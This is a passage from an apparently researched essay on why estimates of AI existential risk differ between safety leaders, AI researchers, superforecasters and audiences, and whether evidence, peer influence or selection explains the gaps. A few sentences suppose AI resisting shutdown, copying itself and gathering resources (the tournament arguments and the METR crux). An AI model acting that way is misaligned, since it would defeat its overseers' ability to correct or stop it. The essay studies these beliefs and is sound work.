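A longer and more personal encounter did change people's answers. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and responses from 89 of them could be matched across both polls.

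The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on "largely unimpeded". People chose from seven ranges. The average, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not move. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so it could move that far when a few people near the middle changed their answers.

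| How much people had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

If listeners took Soares to believe that unimpeded development has about a 95 percent chance of ending in disaster, the average person moved about a seventh of the way towards that estimate. People who had heard only a little moved about a quarter of the way. We would expect this if newcomers defer more because they have little to weigh against the speaker's view, but also if nobody deferred and the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts moved at all.

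Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment also became more confident after seeing each other's answers, and the group did not become reliably more accurate.

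Unlike Field's study, this one had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with Soares, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have affected the answers. The anonymous poll would have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

In June 2023, prominent researchers on both sides debated whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 percent of the audience agreed at the start that the threat was existential. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards LeCun and Mitchell. The share of an audience that votes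 for a view isn't an estimate of probability, and two events are too few to compare formally, but which way opinion moves may depend a lot on who is invited to speak.

The Harvard audience's estimates probably depended more on who chose to attend than on anything Soares said. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2 percent. The Harvard audience was already 34 percentage points above that when it arrived, and the event added six. Some of the gap comes from the assumption of unimpeded development and from more than two years of progress in AI, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about human extinction are unlikely to be typical. Their familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to their estimates before the event. The link Field found between familiarity and concern may have been absent here because even the newcomers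 who attended were unusually worried.

### The summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering for people who lead work on threats to humanity, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine let them publish their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people said 70 percent or more.

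The question didn't mention AI, so the answers aren't strictly p(doom) estimates, although AI dominated the meeting. Some of the spread in the answers comes from the wording, because people understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

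The 59 attendees' estimates vary too widely for everyone to have copied the same founder. But that doesn't mean they reached their views independently. Several camps, each following a different leader, would also produce a wide range, and the organisers didn't ask where the numbers came from.

The answers about timing were closer together. The median attendee expected a 50 percent chance by 2033 of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected such AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. If attendees still took their timelines from a handful of people, as many of Clarke's respondents did, that would explain little of their disagreement about risk.

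One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, which the commenter associated with effective altruism and two of its research hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter also objected that the organisers had told attendees to read memos by some of the most central people in that group, then polled the attendees and reported that the field's leaders agreed. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and called the result an "echo chambre".

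The complaint was mainly about priorities, not the probability of disaster. Several widely read memos urged more work on the danger of a group of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said this danger deserved more or much more effort. It's less clear how the memos would have affected the 25 percent figure, since someone can worry more about such a takeover without changing their estimate of the total risk.

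The organiser replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people who worry about it. The team had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the original picks got fewer votes than others. Many attendees had thought about these questions long before the event, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser didn't have complete data on this. The organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the commenter did.

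Ranking by votes isn't much of a safeguard, because early votes decide what later readers see, just as early downloads decided what later listeners saw in the online music market. The point about timing is stronger, but it is still a guess. On selection, another commenter said the reply had missed the point, because several groups worry about existential risk without sharing the hubs' outlook. This commenter listed people around MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented at the summit. The commenter cared more about whether each group's sharpest critics of the consensus had been invited, and guessed the summit would get a middling score.

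Selection probably affected the risk estimates more than the memos did. A third commenter pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and the organisers had also warned readers about selection. If the organisers kept the submission times, they could check whether the memos affected answers by comparing early ones with late ones, but that comparison would miss any influence the same authors had already had on attendees over the years.

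## How far apart are different groups, and do argument and evidence bring them together?

The safety leaders at the February 2026 summit gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers in general gave 5 percent on a similar question. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 well below 1 percent. Researchers have twice brought worried and unworried people together to argue for weeks or months, and neither side changed its views much. Developments in AI have changed more minds, though mainly about how soon AI will become very powerful.

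### The main estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey and repeated it with over 1,000 researchers in December 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 AI specialists. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the AI results separately.

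The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

| Group | When | Outcome | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
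| 1,321 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | the same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | the same | 2100 | 2.13% |
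| Experts (panel) | 2026 | the same, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| Experts (panel) | 2026 | the same, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% |

The gap between the tournament's two groups depended on the deadline. The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about 8 times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, the experts gave a probability of 0.02 percent and the superforecasters gave 0.0001 percent, a 200-fold difference.

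The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at about 9 percent. People sometimes quote these figures as if they were about AI, but AI accounted for roughly a third of the first and a quarter of the second. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause such a catastrophe, but much less likely to cause extinction.

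The panel's 10 percent estimate assumes rapid AI progress, and its 2 percent estimate assumes slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. An overall estimate also needs the probability of each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement about the panel, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 percent and the slow one 28 percent, though a reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question. If those figures are right, and the risk in the middle scenario is 5 percent (a guess), the overall estimate is a little over 5 percent.

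That is less than half the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same outcome and deadline, even though AI advanced greatly between the two surveys. The most likely reason is that the panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's figure comes from about 30 AI specialists.

The AI Impacts survey has faced the opposite suspicion, that its median of 5 percent is too high because worried researchers were more likely to answer. About 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She also found that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. This is good evidence that a few very worried people didn't produce the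 result.

Other differences between those who answered and those who didn't could make the figure too high or too low. For example, people who were undergraduates in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did tended to give higher estimates.

### How much depends on the question

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question. The first was about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third covered the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent for each of the first two versions and 10 percent for the third.

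Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the third answer should have been no higher than the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine, which apparently doubled the group's estimate.

The format of the answer may matter much more. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues that Grace discusses, people read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X" instead of as percentages. Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A change that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

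Grace doubts that the AI researchers meant anything as small as 0.0001 percent. Someone who believed that would probably type 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which would be odd if thinking more usually led people to reject such estimates. Her argument is convincing for the median, but she accepts that many answers of 0 or 1 percent may stand for something much smaller.

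Which group is more worried can depend on the size of the disaster. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, the median expert 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. In a round held a month earlier, superforecasters were also the group most likely to expect AI to be good for the United States overall. They seem to expect that AI will cause serious accidents and bring large benefits, and that humanity will survive.

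A headline about "catastrophic" risk can therefore refer to very different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. The study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to cybercrime in 2025, and at that rate the total would reach about $105 billion in five years. The panel's experts gave only a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress is rapid.

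### Months of paid argument

The tournament's organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their answers. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they had months to do so and could earn money for persuading others.

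Both sides had substantial arguments to consider. Skeptics said that killing everyone would be very hard because millions live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants answered with arguments like Bostrom's, that an AI would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. They also listed many possible weapons and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once.

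Forecasts for 2100 can't yet be scored for accuracy, so for the long-range questions the organisers asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who did this best. The most successful were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24 percent.

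If people who predict their peers well also predict the world well, the superforecasters' better scores at predicting others' forecasts are a reason to trust their lower estimates. Hadshar thinks that is plausible but points out that superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts with one another. A high score could come from knowing the group's opinions, even if those opinions are wrong.

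Some of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

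So the groups differed much less about whether such AI would eventually lead to extinction than about whether it would do so this century. The comparison isn't exact, because the later questions didn't require AI to be the cause. Some of the superforecasters' increase may come from other dangers, especially by 2200.

The two groups also agreed more about what to do than you would expect from their numbers. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers on reducing threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. They may have thought AI was a smaller danger than nuclear war but a more neglected one.

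### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

The institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It published a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

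In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading and arguing with 11 who weren't. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

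They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that he found the focus on extinction potentially misleading because he thought extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

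| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics may have contributed little even to the worried group's small shift. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried participants an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in over 95 percent of economically important fields.

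The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would raise their estimates. The worried participants said they would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. On average, though, the two sides expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

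Probability theory limits how much any one question can do, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. One example in the summary is a worried person at 25 percent who thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent:

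0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

This was about as informative as the better questions got, but the likelier answer would move her by less than 5 points.

The same rule applies to a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent. If some event would raise his estimate to 25 percent, he can't think the event has more than a 0.4 percent chance of happening, since 0.004 × 25 is 0.1. A confident skeptic must therefore think that evidence strong enough to convert him almost certainly won't appear. It may still appear, so a small expected change doesn't mean the two sides will never agree.

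The most useful questions for one group were often unimportant to the other. Worried participants wanted to know how alignment research would go. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems actually trying to gain power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects, though people argue about these constantly.

### What the disagreement came down to

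The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The worried participants gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. The worried group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

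The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when people reached their continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought had little value for predicting the future.

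The histories of technology and extinction both contain plenty of examples, so finding more won't show which history is the better guide to AI. Which one a person chooses might depend on their training, their temperament or the people they learned from. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and suggested that personality might play a part, but they hadn't measured it.

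For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. People could also just be conforming, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, people who resisted eight weeks of argument from opponents might be easier for their peers to persuade.

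The skeptics took even small risks seriously. One said that skeptics would consider a 1 percent risk high. Another thought a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### Does a good record settle it?

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

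| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the probabilities in each column. Multiplying them assumes that the four tests were independent, and they weren't, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results.

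Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Both groups expected too much from green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Perhaps the experts tended to expect fast change everywhere, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen.

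The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, this can't rule out a modest relationship. But it doesn't support citing the superforecasters' general record as a reason to accept their low p(doom), or the experts' success in forecasting AI benchmarks as a reason to accept a high one.

A later survey had a similar result. Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts of how well AI would do on two difficult tests, one in AI research and one in mathematics, were almost exactly right, but they expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies actually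 earned. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored another 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics, where the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

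These errors are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI progress and any low p(doom) that depends on them. But the superforecasters' answers after the tournament suggest that the correction should be limited. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than fourfold, to 1 percent, which was still below what the experts had said without that assumption. The two groups' remaining disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, and none of the questions answered so far has tested that.

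### How events changed people's forecasts

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. Credit cards rank at about 7, electricity at 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered again in April and May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers across the two rounds.

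| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The difference between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, without anyone organising a debate. By then, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. For example, they predicted that by 2028 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, while experts predicted this for 2030. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, so they had the most reason to change their forecasts.

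About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The scale measures the importance of AI's effects, whether good or bad, so the two groups may have moved closer on that importance without moving closer on AI's danger.

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes updates to its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the group's forecasts had barely changed.

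On November 10 the group made a much larger change, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had expected this sooner than any of the others, and he had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

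Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Before the report, Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. People should change their minds a lot when they see something they thought was that unlikely, so a big revision was reasonable.

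But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Six colleagues who change their minds because of one estimate also provide much less evidence than six people who each reach their own estimate. The group did try several other methods, which gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028, though some of those methods used Anthropic's own reports about how much work AI was doing.

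Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Large changes in expected timing needn't cause equally large changes in p(doom). The panel's experts thought that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. Suppose an expert who accepts their figures raises the chance of rapid progress from 23 to 60 percent and lowers the chance of slow progress from 28 to 10 percent. If the risk in the middle scenario is again 5 percent, the total risk rises from a little over 5 percent to just under 8 percent. The same change in timing could raise p(doom) far more for someone who thinks that safety research needs another ten years.

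### Laboratories and universities

Researchers with similar training can also interpret the same developments differently depending on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking whether AI would take over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

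Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, but academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. Academics were also more skeptical that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

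The interviewees weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. They also didn't ask for a p(doom). METR's estimate a year later suggests that the company researchers were closer to the truth about whether AI could soon speed up research, at least at one company. It doesn't show that AI can do the research alone.

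Participants explained the split in several ways. Company researchers had watched AI improve from the inside, had seen earlier objections fail, and discussed the subject at work with their managers' encouragement. Academics had seen big promises in the field go unmet for decades, and some thought they could lose funding or look like cranks if they talked about an intelligence explosion. The more skeptical participants said that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors.

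Several people at the companies also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities to work there. These moves make academics more skeptical on average and company researchers less skeptical, even if no one changes their mind.

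## Can evidence, influence and selection be told apart?

The median risk estimate among people who lead work on AI safety is about five times as high as among AI researchers in general. Evidence, influence or selection could produce that gap, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which did, however many people answer it. Researchers would also need to know what people believed earlier and who met by chance. So far they have collected very little of this information.

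### A worried field that nobody persuaded

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who have thought a little about AI, the more worried people are more likely to take a job in AI safety.

| p(doom) | People | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The median estimate is 2 percent among all 1,000 people and 50 percent among the 37 who join, while the mean rises from 8.4 percent to 30 percent. The estimates differ because of who joined, since nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new. An outsider who heard that most of the field's members put the risk at 50 percent would therefore learn mainly about who applied to join.

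The joining rates are invented, but even much milder ones have a large effect. If 1, 2 and 4 percent of the three groups joined, the field would have 15 members, with a median estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 17 percent.

The average estimate can also change because people leave. Suppose that within a year, four of the seven least worried members and two of the ten in the middle find other work. The mean rises from 30 to 35 percent, although everyone who stayed gives the same answer as before. Someone comparing the two years' surveys might assume that some news had alarmed the field.

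A different history could produce the same 37 answers. Suppose people join regardless of what they believe, and 26 of the 37 start at 2 percent, 7 at 10 percent and 4 at 50 percent. A persuasive founder could then move 16 of the people at 2 percent up to 50 percent and another 3 up to 10 percent. An alarming experiment that anyone can repeat could change the same 19 people's minds in the same way. In both cases, 7 people end up at 2 percent, 10 at 10 percent and 20 at 50 percent.

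A field formed by selection may still be right. The 100 people who began at 50 percent may have had good reasons, and people who understand a danger should be more likely to work on it. But if only selection brought them together, their agreement is no evidence beyond the reasons they already had.

### Why a bigger survey doesn't help

The economist Charles Manski called one form of this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when a researcher can infer from how people in groups behave that the group's average behavior affects its members. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could watch for years without working out whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person,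 or something else moved both.

A small model shows why. Suppose a researcher's p(doom), in percentage points, depends on how many alarming experiments she has studied and on the average p(doom) at her institute:

estimate = a × experiments + b × institute's average.

If everyone at the institute has studied the same experiments, they all give the same estimate, which is also the average. So

average = a × experiments / (1 − b).

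At an institute where everyone has studied ten experiments, the average is 20 percent. That fits a = 2 and b = 0, which means each experiment adds two points and colleagues have no influence. It fits a = 1 and b = 0.5 equally well, in which case half of the 20 points come from colleagues repeating one another's worries. Both versions also predict 10 percent at an institute where everyone has studied five experiments, so even a survey of a thousand institutes like these couldn't distinguish them.

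Evidence and influence can be told apart if colleagues have studied different numbers of experiments. Within one institute, a person who has studied one more experiment than a colleague should have an estimate that is higher by a. Between institutes, one more experiment on average should raise the average estimate by a / (1 − b). If these differences are one point and two points, b must be 0.5. Manski shows in his 1991 draft of the article that such a comparison works only if the characteristics that define the groups are "moderately" related to the ones that affect behaviour directly. If they match perfectly, colleagues don't differ from each other, and if they are unrelated, the institutes have the same average.

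The comparison also requires knowing whose opinions each person pays attention to. Manski proved that a researcher who doesn't know this can't work it out from behaviour, or even establish that there is any influence. This is a serious obstacle in AI safety, because a newcomer in London may listen mostly to people in Berkeley whom she has never met. If worried people prefer certain institutes, those institutes will have high averages for a reason the model leaves out, and the estimate of influence will wrongly include that effect.

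Manski thought such problems explained why many economists could regard social influence as an illusion while sociologists treated it as fundamental. The available data couldn't rule out either view.

In the 2006 lecture, he recommends starting with what the data show without any assumptions. About 15 percent of the people invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took part, and half of those who answered its main extinction question said 5 percent or more. If we assume nothing about the other 85 percent, the share of all invited researchers who would say 5 percent or more could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. Grace's checks make the extremes very unlikely, but only if nothing else about the people who didn't reply made them unusually worried or unworried.

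### Friends who jump off the same bridge

Following people over time helps less than it seems to. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with a question parents ask a child, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" The child, Ian, might say yes because Joey inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges or of roller coasters, or because they are both on a collapsing bridge and jumping is sensible. The difference matters because holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

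Joey's p(doom) in January could predict Ian's in June, even after allowing for what Ian said in January, without Joey having influenced him. Suppose they became friends because both enjoy long speculative arguments, and this taste is slowly making both of them more worried. Joey's January estimate is then evidence of how much he enjoys such arguments and, because they are friends, of how much Ian does. Ian's taste for them affects his June estimate, so Joey's estimate would help predict it even if the two had never discussed AI.

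Researchers can solve this by measuring the shared taste, if they know what it is. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. The study compared people who were alike on 46 recorded characteristics. If any other characteristic affected both friendship and interest in the service, its effect would still have looked like influence.

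A cleverer test uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's behavior should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. If they merely share a taste, each should predict the other equally well. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this reasoning to argue that obesity spreads between friends. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same lopsided pattern in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can happen when the people others look up to differ systematically from their admirers. Founders differ from newcomers in many ways, so a founder's views could predict a newcomer's better than the reverse even if neither influenced the other.

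The opposite mistake is also possible. If philosophers mostly talk to philosophers and engineers to engineers, a worry that one philosopher picks up by chance may spread among philosophers and never reach the engineers. A survey would then find that philosophers worry more, and readers might look for the cause in philosophical training. Shalizi and Thomas found in simulations that a trait with no effect of its own can become a strong predictor this way.

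Friends and colleagues also share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate problem from the tendency of similar people to form ties, and calls both nearly ubiquitous in social networks. Ten people at one laboratory may become alarmed in the same week because they all saw the same test fail.

Anthropologists faced a related problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented figures on marriage customs in about 350 societies and argued that some customs went together because one led to the other. Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, asked how many of the societies were independent. If neighbouring peoples had copied their customs from each other or inherited them from common ancestors, Tylor had counted the same case many times. Anthropologists often deal with this, now called Galton's problem, by choosing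 one society from each related group, but doing the same with p(doom) estimates would require knowing who learned from whom.

### How much evidence would explain the gap?

If evidence explains why safety leaders say 25 percent and other AI researchers say 5 percent, we can calculate how strong it must be. Odds of 5 percent are 1 to 19, and odds of 25 percent are 1 to 3. Moving from one to the other takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of

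(1/3) / (1/19) = 19/3, or about 6.

The leaders would need to have seen something about six times as likely in a world where AI ends in disaster as in one where it doesn't. Three independent observations would also be enough if each were almost twice as likely in the disaster world. But if all three came from the same source and amounted to a single observation, they would justify moving only from 5 to about 9 percent.

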